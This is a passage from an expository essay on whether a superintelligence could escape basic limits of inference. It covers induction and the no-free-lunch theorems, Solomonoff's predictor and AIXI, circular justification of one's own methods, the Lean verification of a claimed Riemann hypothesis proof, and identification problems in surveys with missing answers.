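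Goodman's own solution does depend on humans, because he preferred to extrapolate with words that people had already used in many past predictions. A superintelligence that developed its own concepts could have a very different record of use, so applying Goodman's solution could lead it to different predictions.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, express a similar difficulty in terms of learning algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

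Suppose a learner has tried five of the eight kinds and found them all tasty. The three untried kinds can still turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. One learner expects the pattern to continue and predicts that all three are tasty, while another expects the opposite.

| Tasty kinds among the three untried | Ways this can happen | Errors when predicting "all tasty" | Errors when predicting "none tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
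| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each learner makes 12 errors in 24 predictions across the eight possibilities, an average error rate of one half. Every other learner does too, because each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight possibilities, so any prediction about it is wrong in four.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The average gives each of the eight possibilities the same weight. Critics objected to this equal weighting, which assumes that the five tried kinds carry no information about the other three. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, described the result as a random universe "in which learning is impossible", and our world does not look like that.

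Wolpert replies that the burden of proof is on anyone who uses an algorithm to show that it suits the actual world. He adds that one algorithm wins under as many non-uniform weightings as the other does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the assumption of uniformity one level up, because it weights the weightings equally. They also see no reason to believe that any objective distribution generates the learning problems we meet. On their view, Wolpert has to defend his uniform weighting as much as his critics have to defend theirs.

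Laplace's urn example supports this criticism. Laplace treated all proportions of white balls as equally probable, so his predictions change quickly as balls are drawn. If we instead treat all sequences of draws as equally probable, the next ball has a 50% chance of being white even after a hundred white ones. Both priors spread probability evenly, so the rule "assume nothing and treat all possibilities alike" does not determine what to believe.

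A weaker result holds without any averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Each such learner therefore has an inductive bias, a leaning towards some generalisations that does not come from the data, though the result does not make all learners equal.

More observations help as long as they cover the cases in question. Someone who has tried all eight kinds of oatmeal has nothing left to infer. But 100 yes-or-no features allow about 10³⁰ kinds. As with the sealed program in the first section, that is too many for even a very fast machine to try one by one, so it would have to generalise to most of them from those it had tried.

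### Solomonoff's universal predictor

If every learner needs a bias, one might look for the most general bias possible. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every pattern a computer could produce. It predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones as follows:

1. Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run every possible program. This is the reference machine.
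2. Treat each program as a hypothesis, namely that the world's data are the program's output.
3. Give a program that is L bits long the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves it. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at 1 or below.
4. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
5. Predict the next digit according to the weight of the remaining programs.

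If only two programs remained, a 10-bit one that continues with 0 and a 13-bit one that continues with 1, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of 0. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, uses these weights as its prior over environments.

Solomonoff's method has a guaranteed limit on its errors. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the data, and we always bet on the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever we bet on the wrong digit, we discard the programs that predicted it, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. We never discard the true program, so the remaining weight can't fall below that program's own weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most 1,000 times. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong bets, however long the sequence continues.

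A similar bound covers worlds that contain chance. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, and the shortest program for that distribution has K bits, then

expected sum of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

up to a constant that depends on the machine. For K = 1,000 the right-hand side is about 347. The sum runs over infinitely many predictions, so the errors must eventually become very small.

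The guarantee holds only if the data come from a computable source and the reasoner can carry out the method. No computer can carry it out exactly, because discarding the right programs requires knowing which of them will ever print another digit, and no algorithm can determine that in general (the halting problem).

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes one line in one language may take pages in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other if we put a translator in front of the program, so the length of the shortest program for a pattern never differs between two machines by more than the length of the longer translator between them.

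That difference is fixed, but it may be large. Suppose switching machines adds 1,000 bits to one hypothesis and nothing to its rival. The prior odds between them then change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. To reverse this, a reasoner needs 1,000 bits of evidence, such as 1,000 independent observations that are each twice as probable under the disfavoured hypothesis. A system that takes in gigabytes could easily receive that much, but not while the hypotheses agree about everything observable, as green and grue may for the next century.

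After seeing any data, we can even build a universal machine that favours whatever continuation we choose. The machine prints the data and that continuation when it receives the one-bit program "0", and runs an ordinary program when the input starts with "1". The chosen continuation then has a prior weight of one half, and every ordinary hypothesis is only one bit longer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that guarantees in learning theory apply only if we choose the language independently of the data, which rules out building the machine this way. But this requirement doesn't determine which of the infinitely many languages to choose.

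### Putnam's argument and its sequel

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method of prediction, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the one to which the method assigns the lower probability, given the digits so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the method is, and the method never assigns more than a 50% chance to the digit that comes next.

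Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument because it is not computable. A program can still approximate its weights from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) that this does not make the method computable enough to count as a universal learning machine. Each prediction is a ratio of two weights, and as the approximations of both weights rise, their ratio may rise or fall, so the predictions are harder to approximate than the weights. If we admit all methods whose predictions can be approximated in this weaker sense, we can use the same argument to construct, for each one, a sequence on which it fails.

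Putnam's result also has the weaker form that for every learner, there is some sequence it fails to predict. A more powerful machine that can simulate the first learner will predict that sequence perfectly, but will fail on a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report related theorems by the philosopher Gordon Belot, which show that for every computable learner, some other learner succeeds in all the same situations and in further ones. So there is no best learner, however much learners improve. A superintelligence could learn patterns that no human can, and still miss some that another machine would learn.

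### When the starting point determines the evidence

Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a poor choice of reference machine because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so it may never see the data that would correct it. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent. For any computable way of behaving, such as always pulling the left lever, there is a reference machine on which AIXI gives a high prior weight to the hypothesis that any other action leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward from the left lever, it keeps pulling it and never finds out that the hypothesis is false. More computation does not help,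 since AIXI already has an unlimited amount and reasons correctly from its prior.

Unlike AIXI, real agents can explore at random or because someone instructs them to. Exploration can supply the missing evidence, but it is risky if some actions are irreversible. An agent facing several levers, one of them fatal, can't learn which one it is by trying them all. How much risk an agent should take before it has the evidence therefore depends on its prior, whether it is a human or a superintelligence.

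### Can a reasoner avoid the assumption?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tries to show that it is the best available option. His strategy, meta-induction, tracks how well every accessible prediction method has done and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the methods that have done better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strategy's success rate provably converges to that of the best of these methods, whatever the data.

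In a standard version of the theorem, with N methods and T predictions, the average loss exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln N / (2T)) on a scale from 0 to 1. For 10,000 predictions, this bound is about 0.019 with 1,000 methods and about 0.026 with a million, so a superintelligence could compare far more methods than people can and still lose little accuracy.

This result does not assume that nature is uniform. But it guarantees success only relative to the methods in the pool, so if they all fail, meta-induction may fail too. Schurz argues that meta-induction now favours ordinary induction because ordinary induction has the best record so far. Sterkenburg objects that this supports following induction for the next prediction, as long as induction has nearly all the weight, but does not support a general policy of following it.

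Norton's material theory of induction holds that particular facts justify each inductive inference, rather than one principle behind them all. If one sample of the element bismuth melts at 271°C, that is good evidence that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally share their melting point. But one sample of wax is poor evidence of the melting point of all wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. If Norton is right, Hume's premise 5 fails, because an argument for one inference can rest on facts other than those it is meant to support.

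But we learned those facts by induction too, so they need further facts to support them. Norton thinks this regress ends harmlessly, while Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism. The theory explains well why knowledge makes induction easier. A superintelligence that knew more chemistry could generalise safely from fewer samples. But the theory doesn't explain how a reasoner with no facts about the unobserved could get its first one.

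The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no justification, but argued that science doesn't use it. Scientists propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them, and refutation is deductive: if a hypothesis implies a result that does not occur, the hypothesis is false. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that many conflicting hypotheses always remain unrefuted. "Bread nourishes" and "bread has nourished until now but will stop" have both survived every test so far, and someone deciding whether to eat bread has to choose between them.

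In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends Popper's view by arguing that science looks for good explanations, which are hard to vary while still accounting for what they explain. The hypothesis that bread stopped nourishing yesterday is easy to vary, because any other date would do as well and nothing explains the change. That is a sensible reason to reject it, and it probably describes what scientists do better than counting confirming cases does. Deutsch would deny that a preference for hard-to-vary explanations has to make a theory probable, so he does not need the proof that Hume asked for. But he, and a superintelligence that followed his method, would still start from a preference that evidence alone did not select.

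### Does simplicity help?

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, is the best-known candidate for such a starting point. It favours green over grue, at least in our language. But the advice may have no support besides the belief that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg offers a defence that doesn't need that belief. It applies to a learner that sorts cases into two groups, and it measures the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines on a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't do so for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. A class that can fit any labelling gives its user no reason to be impressed when it fits the actual one. (Simplicity in this sense is not the number of parameters. Sine waves with a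 single adjustable parameter have an infinite VC dimension.)

Suppose that we arrange hypotheses in a series of increasingly flexible classes. Structural risk minimisation chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its error on the data and a penalty proportional to

√((d + log(1/w) + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here d is the VC dimension of its class, w is a weight we assign to the class in advance, δ is the failure probability we accept for the guarantee, and m is the number of examples. The penalty measures how far the error on new cases may differ from the error on the data.

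We can compare this method with one that ignores simplicity and searches the largest class, using 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. If a good hypothesis lies in the 25th class, the penalty term is a little over half as large as the other method's. If only the 100th class contains one, the term is about 2% larger. We therefore gain much more if the truth is simple than we lose if it isn't. Because the penalty is small for a simple hypothesis, a bad fit is also informative, and we know to start again with different classes. Sterkenburg concludes that trading fit for simplicity is a good method even for someone who has no view on whether the world is simple.

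In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject appeals to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague, note that people interpret it very differently, and suspect that superintelligent machines might too. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis at all, rather than report what every plausible hypothesis consistent with the evidence predicts.

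Their criticism is strong against its main target, the use of simplicity as a prior over environments, as in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence. It is much weaker against Sterkenburg, who gives simplicity an exact meaning and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more probable. They quote his statement that an earlier version of his argument doesn't rely on the truth being simple, but they doubt that simplicity matters much for decisions beyond the complexity of algorithms.

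Both sides need assumptions. Sterkenburg's guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, which he acknowledges is a kind of uniformity principle. They also depend on how we arranged the classes, which the theory does not specify. Dominitz and Manski need a list of possible states of the world before they can report what each one predicts. If the list for the oatmeal includes all eight possibilities, they can report only that anywhere from none to all of the untried kinds are tasty. To say anything more useful, they have to leave some possibilities out, and the five bowls do not determine which.

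Many modern neural networks are flexible enough to fit almost any labelling, yet they predict new cases well even without an explicit penalty for complexity. Sterkenburg leaves open what this means for Occam's razor. By the no-free-lunch theorem, these networks must still have some bias that suits the data they are given. This bias may come from their architecture or training procedure, and engineers can rely on it without being able to describe it.

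### What more data can and cannot remove

The influence of a prior often shrinks quickly as evidence accumulates. In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules that includes Laplace's. For two colours the probability that the next ball is white is

(w + k) / (N + 2k)

where a larger k makes the reasoner slower to learn. Suppose that 90 of 100 balls are white. A reasoner with k = 1 gives the next white ball a probability of 89%, and one with k = 100 says 63%. After 90,000 white balls in 100,000 draws, both say 90% to within a tenth of a percentage point. A superintelligence that takes in more data could reach this agreement much sooner than people do.

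A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins generalises this. If two reasoners agree about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that their forecasts will converge as they observe the same data. The condition excludes someone who gives zero probability to what is actually happening. It also excludes a reasoner who treats all sequences of draws as equally probable (an infinitely large k), and who would still put the chance that the next ball is white at 50% after a million white balls.

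Convergence may also take arbitrarily long. Sterkenburg discusses a learner that memorises every case it has seen and answers "no" to all others. If the possible cases can be listed one after another, and the examples keep coming from a fixed distribution, its error rate eventually approaches the lowest possible, even though it never generalises. A guarantee of eventual convergence is therefore weak support for what a reasoner believes today, and a superintelligence, like any reasoner, has to act after finitely many observations.

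Every learner that goes beyond its data needs a starting assumption, and by the test from the first section this is a structural limit. The assumption's influence on a particular forecast, however, is often a resource limit. That influence shrinks as the learner gathers evidence, provided that it has not ruled out the truth in advance, the rival hypotheses disagree about something it can observe, and its own choices do not prevent it from getting the evidence. If the relevant data cannot be obtained at all, the influence remains.

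Humans and a superintelligence face this problem for the same reason, but a superintelligence could handle it better. People can't easily replace the expectations that evolution and upbringing gave them. A superintelligence could repeat an analysis under a thousand different priors to see which conclusions change, collect data to settle those conclusions where possible, and report which ones still depend on its choice of prior.

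## Justifying one's own methods and trusting one's own tools

A superintelligence that repeated an analysis under a thousand priors would still rely on its method of analysis, its memory and its instruments. It could check each of these, but only by using another of them or the same one again.

### The problem of the criterion

A reasoner needs a method for sorting true beliefs from false ones, such as comparing claims with observations. But to know that the method is good, the reasoner has to check that it mostly picks out true beliefs, which requires already knowing which beliefs are true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who revived this ancient puzzle in 1973, called it the problem of the criterion.

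Chisholm distinguished three responses to the problem. A particularist starts with clear cases of knowledge, such as "I have two hands", and works out from them which methods are good. A methodist starts with a method, such as trusting only the senses, and accepts whatever follows from it. A sceptic says neither is entitled to their starting point. Chisholm sided with the particularists, but he admitted that every answer, including his own, begs the question.

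Scientists who set measurement standards faced a similar circle, because nobody could test a scale without an object of known mass, or find the object's mass without a scale. They ended it by defining the kilogram as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, a definition that lasted until 2019. This worked because a unit is a convention, but defining a method as reliable does not make it reliable.

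Justifying a belief raises the same difficulty. Someone believes the milk is fresh because of the date on the carton, and trusts the date because dairies print dates accurately. If we keep asking why, the chain of reasons can continue forever (a regress), return to an earlier reason (a circle), or end at an unsupported claim (a stopping point). In Hume's argument about induction, the chain forms a circle because it returns to the uniformity principle.

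A chain of reasons must go on forever, loop back on itself or stop. Philosophers have defended all three options, but each has a well-known weakness. If the chain goes on forever, every reason still depends on another. If it loops, it can support false beliefs as well as true ones, as long as they fit together. If it stops, the stopping point looks arbitrary. A superintelligence could follow the chain much further than a person can, for example from a belief that food has spoiled to the chemistry of spoilage and the physics behind it, but it would still face the same three options.

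### A gauge that confirms itself

In 1986 the philosopher William Alston examined what he called epistemic circularity, which is using a method to support its own reliability. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example of what philosophers call bootstrapping, which shows how easily such circularity can produce a worthless confirmation. A driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, so the gauge was right. After a hundred readings she has a hundred apparent successes and no failures, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

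Bayes' rule shows where she went wrong. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the gauge works. The gauge is certain to agree with itself whether it works or not, so the hundred matches should leave her confidence at 80%. A dipstick would give her real evidence. If it agrees with a working gauge 95% of the time and with a broken one 20% of the time, a single agreement should raise her confidence to 95%.

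A self-test provides evidence to the extent that a faulty method would probably fail it. People have used sight to discover some of its own faults, as when a stick looks bent in water and straight once someone pulls it out. But Alston argued that we cannot show that the senses as a whole are reliable without using them, since someone has to read or hear even an optician's report.

### More sensors, an audit or a copy

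Checking a gauge against a dipstick helps because the two fail for different reasons. Suppose a yes-or-no sensor is wrong 1% of the time. With three sensors whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each sensor's errors come from a design flaw that makes all the sensors wrong at once, the majority of three is wrong about 0.51% of the time, and the majority of a thousand is still wrong about 0.5% of the time. Agreement among the thousand can't reveal the flaw, because they also agree when it makes them all wrong.

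An exact copy of a digital superintelligence would be of little use for checking its reasoning. A deterministic program and its copy reach the same answer from the same evidence, so the copy can reveal a random hardware fault but will repeat any mistake in their shared reasoning. A system with different training or evidence would be more useful.

An outside auditor that uses different methods would be an even better check. But to decide how much weight to give the auditor's agreement, the reasoner has to use its own methods to estimate how often the two of them make the same mistake. The audit replaces trust in one method with the weaker assumption that two different methods rarely fail together, but the justification is still circular.

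A superintelligence could check its own methods far better than people can check theirs. It could read its own code, test itself on millions of problems and build checkers that work on different principles. The risk of an undetected error therefore comes largely from limited resources, but even with unlimited resources it would have to trust some method before it could start checking.

### Worley's argument about ideal reasoners

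Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives two reasons why nobody can eliminate every assumption. The first is that finding a complete proof can take too long. The second, which he considers worse, is that nobody can know anything reliably without already knowing something reliably. Like Alston, he calls this problem epistemic circularity, but he means something broader than methods that support themselves. He thinks the problem probably has no complete solution, and that the least bad response is a form of particularism in which we treat some unproven claims as known and reason from them. He compares these claims to the axioms of a formal logic and relates them to Solomonoff's universal prior.

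Worley holds that even an ideal reasoner like AIXI, which starts from that prior, faces the problem. His computational reason does not apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computation. But AIXI interprets every observation through its prior and has no independent way to assess that prior. For example, AIXI can't discover that its environment is uncomputable, because its prior gives every such environment a probability of zero.

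One could object that AIXI has no problem to solve, since it only calculates which action to take next and never evaluates whether its method is justified. The problem arises only for someone deciding whether to rely on AIXI in this world, including an AIXI-like system that could evaluate its own method. Worley's argument also assumes that reliable knowledge requires earlier reliable knowledge, a premise many philosophers reject.

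### Three replies

Externalists hold that a method can give knowledge even if its user has no evidence that it is reliable. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A child can know there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about eyes. This reply denies Worley's premise and lets the chain of reasons end.

Vogel intended his gauge example as an objection to this view. If the gauge is reliable, the driver knows each time that the tank is full, and the externalist seems to have to accept her proof that the gauge works. Externalists can answer that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, since it leads to the conclusion that a gauge is reliable whether or not it is. That answer seems right, but the driver can still conclude only that if her gauge is reliable, she knows how much fuel she has. A superintelligence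 could likewise know a great deal if its methods are reliable, but its users would still have to find out whether they are.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a kind of circular reasoning in his 2008 essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". When he asks whether he should trust his brain, or whether he should trust Occam's razor, he can only use his current brain and standards to answer. He considers this different from ordinary circular argument because everything is open to question and the examination may lead him to revise his methods. No mind can do better by starting without any methods, since it could not then examine anything.

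This reply explains how a reasoner can improve its methods from within, but coherence alone does not identify the right ones. Yudkowsky himself imagines beings who expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a rule that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before. Their beliefs support one another as well as ours do. Yudkowsky accepts that he has no argument that would convince them, but he doesn't see this as a reason to abandon his own standards.

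A more pragmatic reply is that nobody needs certainty. This answers the demand for a proof, but it doesn't solve the driver's problem. If she is 80% confident that her fuel gauge works, reading it again leaves her at 80%, because even under a lower standard of proof the reading isn't evidence that the gauge works. She can still act sensibly at 80% by carrying a spare can of fuel.

Worley develops this idea for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests. Since we cannot judge how likely our basic assumptions are to be true, he proposes choosing them by what would happen if they were false. He considers it far worse to trust an alignment scheme that fails than to reject one that would have worked. He therefore advises against building an AI that takes the existence of moral facts for granted. It is safer to assume that AI systems don't have minds, but he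 recommends assuming that they do because he expects schemes that ignore minds to fail. This choice depends on his beliefs about what will work, which also need support.

### Trusting a proof that nobody fully understands

Mathematicians faced a practical version of the problem in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an accompanying paper. He published 175,187 files of code in the language Lean, containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a written version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself had not mastered large parts of the argument.

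Human reviewers already had trouble with much shorter proofs. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were "99% sure" it was correct. Thomas Hales, one of its authors, then started a project, completed in 2014, to have a computer check every step.

Lean divides this work between a large program, the elaborator, and a small one, the kernel. The elaborator translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal formal language, and the kernel checks the translated proof step by step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms however anyone found the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

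Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular. It responds that Claude is a statistical system while the kernel follows exact rules, and that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so one version is unlikely to share another's bug. The check is valuable because the errors have different causes, as with the gauge and the dipstick.

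### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions for any AI-generated proof in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly the stated theorem?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

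Alpöge used the formal statement already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. The hypothesis is that if the function is zero at a point s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Maier reports that members of the community read the definitions by hand and found that they state the classical hypothesis.

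There is also a less direct check on the statement. Combined with earlier work in Lean, the proof yields Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of the divisors of n for every whole number n above 5,040:

sum of divisors of n < e^γ × n × log log n, where γ ≈ 0.577

Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It is stated without the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function would not affect the inequality's meaning.

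Dozens of people compiled the code. Compiling alone is not enough, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that the build may leave out the file containing the main theorem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files passed. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a second build on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

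Code can also compile but prove the wrong thing. If an author quietly redefined the zeta function so that it had no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem is identical to Mathlib's.

Bugs are a realistic concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof look valid, although an extra axiom in its list of assumptions revealed the problem. Participants in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) discussed how hard it is to guarantee that a proof is valid when its author may be trying to cheat. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and four independently written kernels accepted the complete export. On the morning of 22 November, Maier still listed some full runs of Lean's own kernel as unfinished, though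 that kernel had accepted every file separately. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof, sees no sign that the proof exploits a bug in them, and concludes that it passes all four of Buzzard's tests.

### What remains on trust

Lean's website promises that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". That guarantee has conditions, which the checks made much safer but could not remove.

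People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If people misread the statement, every checking program would still accept its proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* overlooks this when it claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Before the certification, James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, but warned that one has to make sure that Lean is proving the intended claim, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

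The kernels could also share a mistake. Writing them in different programming languages protects against coding errors, but they all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all. To address this, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the communities' joint statement, which describes these proofs as "relative to set theory". Relying on them therefore requires trusting set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

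Hardware is probably the smallest worry. A random memory error is very unlikely to produce the same wrong result on many machines, though a design fault shared by their processors might.

Lean's three axioms are also assumptions. Roughly, under these axioms, two propositions that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and related objects become equal once grouped into classes. Most mathematicians accept all of this. But if the axioms contradicted one another, one could prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation in Lean.

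None of this is a practical reason to doubt the result. In a joint statement on 21 November, also quoted by Mint, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt said it was extremely likely to be correct, though no human understood it yet. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

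A shorter proof that people could follow would help them understand the result. It would also let them check it, and their errors would have different causes from a kernel's. A superintelligence might not need the shorter proof, but when it reached the last of the 17 million lines, it would be trusting its memory of the earlier ones, as a person does on the second page of an ordinary proof.

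## Missing evidence that reasoning cannot replace

A reasoner with reliable methods, memory and instruments can still lack the evidence it needs. When a third of the people in a survey don't answer, even a perfect analysis of the other answers does not reveal what those people would have said. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning a problem of inference that more data of the same type does not reduce. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski use missing data to caution anyone who expects a superintelligence to solve every kind of problem.

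### A survey with missing answers

Suppose that a survey puts a yes-or-no question to a random sample, that 67% respond, and that 60% of those say yes. The response rate is realistic. Dominitz and Manski report 67.1% in July 2025 for the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey of households, down from close to 90% a decade earlier. The share of the whole population that would say yes is then

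0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × (share of "yes" among non-respondents)

The survey provides every number here except the last, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true share therefore lies between 40.2%, if none of the non-respondents would have said yes, and 73.2%, if all of them would have. The width of this interval, 33 percentage points, is the share of people who did not respond.

A larger sample barely helps, because it reduces only the uncertainty from chance variation. That uncertainty is about three points at each end of the interval with 1,000 people and about a tenth of a point with a million, but the 33 points in the middle remain.

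To see why this holds for every reasoner, compare two populations that differ only in their non-respondents, who would all say yes in one and all say no in the other. A survey produces the same data in both, so any method of analysis gives the same estimate for both. That estimate must be wrong by at least 16.5 points in one of them. (The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 56.7%, rather than the 60% that most people would report.)

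By the test from the first section, the limit is structural for anyone who has only the survey and assumes nothing about the people who didn't answer, but it is a lack of resources for anyone who can find out more about them. If government records contained the answers of half the non-respondents, the interval would shrink to 16.5 points.

### What assumptions add

Researchers usually fill the gap with an assumption. The most common is that answers are "missing at random", meaning that non-respondents would have answered like respondents of the same age, sex, income and so on. Under the simplest version, which ignores those characteristics, the true share in the example would be exactly 60%.

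Sometimes there is good reason to believe that missing answers resemble the recorded ones, for instance if a computer fault deleted a third of the forms at random. But people's reasons for not answering are often related to what their answers would have been. Economists noticed this problem when studying wages. People take a job only if it pays more than a personal minimum, so wage data leave out many of the low offers that people turned down. Someone who assumed that the missing offers resembled the recorded ones would overestimate what employers offer.

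A researcher can also make a weaker assumption and accept a less precise answer:

| Assumption about non-respondents | True share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2% to 73.2% |
| Their share of "yes" is within 10 points of the respondents' | 56.7% to 63.3% |
| Their share is the same as the respondents' | 60% |

More precise conclusions require stronger assumptions, which make them less credible. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". For the assumptions in this table, the law follows from probability theory, because "the same" is a special case of "within 10 points" and so can't be more probable. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a pollster. However, the law only applies to assumptions judged from the same state of knowledge. A reasoner who discovered why people had not answered might be more confident in the strong assumption than we are in the weak one.

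Election polls depend almost entirely on such assumptions. In a poll from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski analyse, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. With no assumption about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Even if we assume that his support among them was within five points of his support among respondents, his overall support could have been above or below 50%.

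### Would an AI find better assumptions?

Dominitz and Manski conclude that AI systems of the current type will not do better than humans at finding credible assumptions about missing data. This forecast does not follow from the mathematics. The bound proves that every reasoner needs either an assumption or a new type of data, but it does not show who will be better at finding them.

Their evidence for the forecast comes from published research on machine learning. They found that it mostly fills gaps with artificial values, treats "missing at random" as the default, and never uses weaker assumptions that lead to an interval. But they did not give any AI system a survey and ask it to propose assumptions, so their evidence is about the habits of machine-learning researchers. A language model can recommend statistical methods that its developers never used.

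Having more data about each person would not necessarily solve the problem. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that "missing at random", the assumption that non-respondents would answer as similar respondents do, becomes more believable as researchers record more about each person. That would favour a system that knows thousands of facts about everyone. Manski replied that there is no general reason to expect this. Suppose half of the respondents and half of the non-respondents would say yes, so the assumption is true of the population as a whole. Among the young, however, 60% of respondents and 40% of non-respondents would say yes, and among the equally numerous old these percentages are reversed. An analyst who made the assumption separately for each age group would be wrong about both groups.

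Dominitz and Manski also qualify their forecast. They admit that they don't know what AI companies are doing privately, and they do not rule out that AI will one day find a way of making decisions under uncertainty that no human can now imagine. They also say little about whether machines could collect new types of data, which may be where a superintelligence would help most. If it got answers from all 1,000 people in a random sample of non-respondents to a very large survey, perhaps by visiting them, it would know the true share to within about one percentage point. Some people might still refuse to answer, but far fewer than a third.

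### From correlation to cause

Some data are missing because no one could ever collect them. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. The outcome that did not happen is called a counterfactual.

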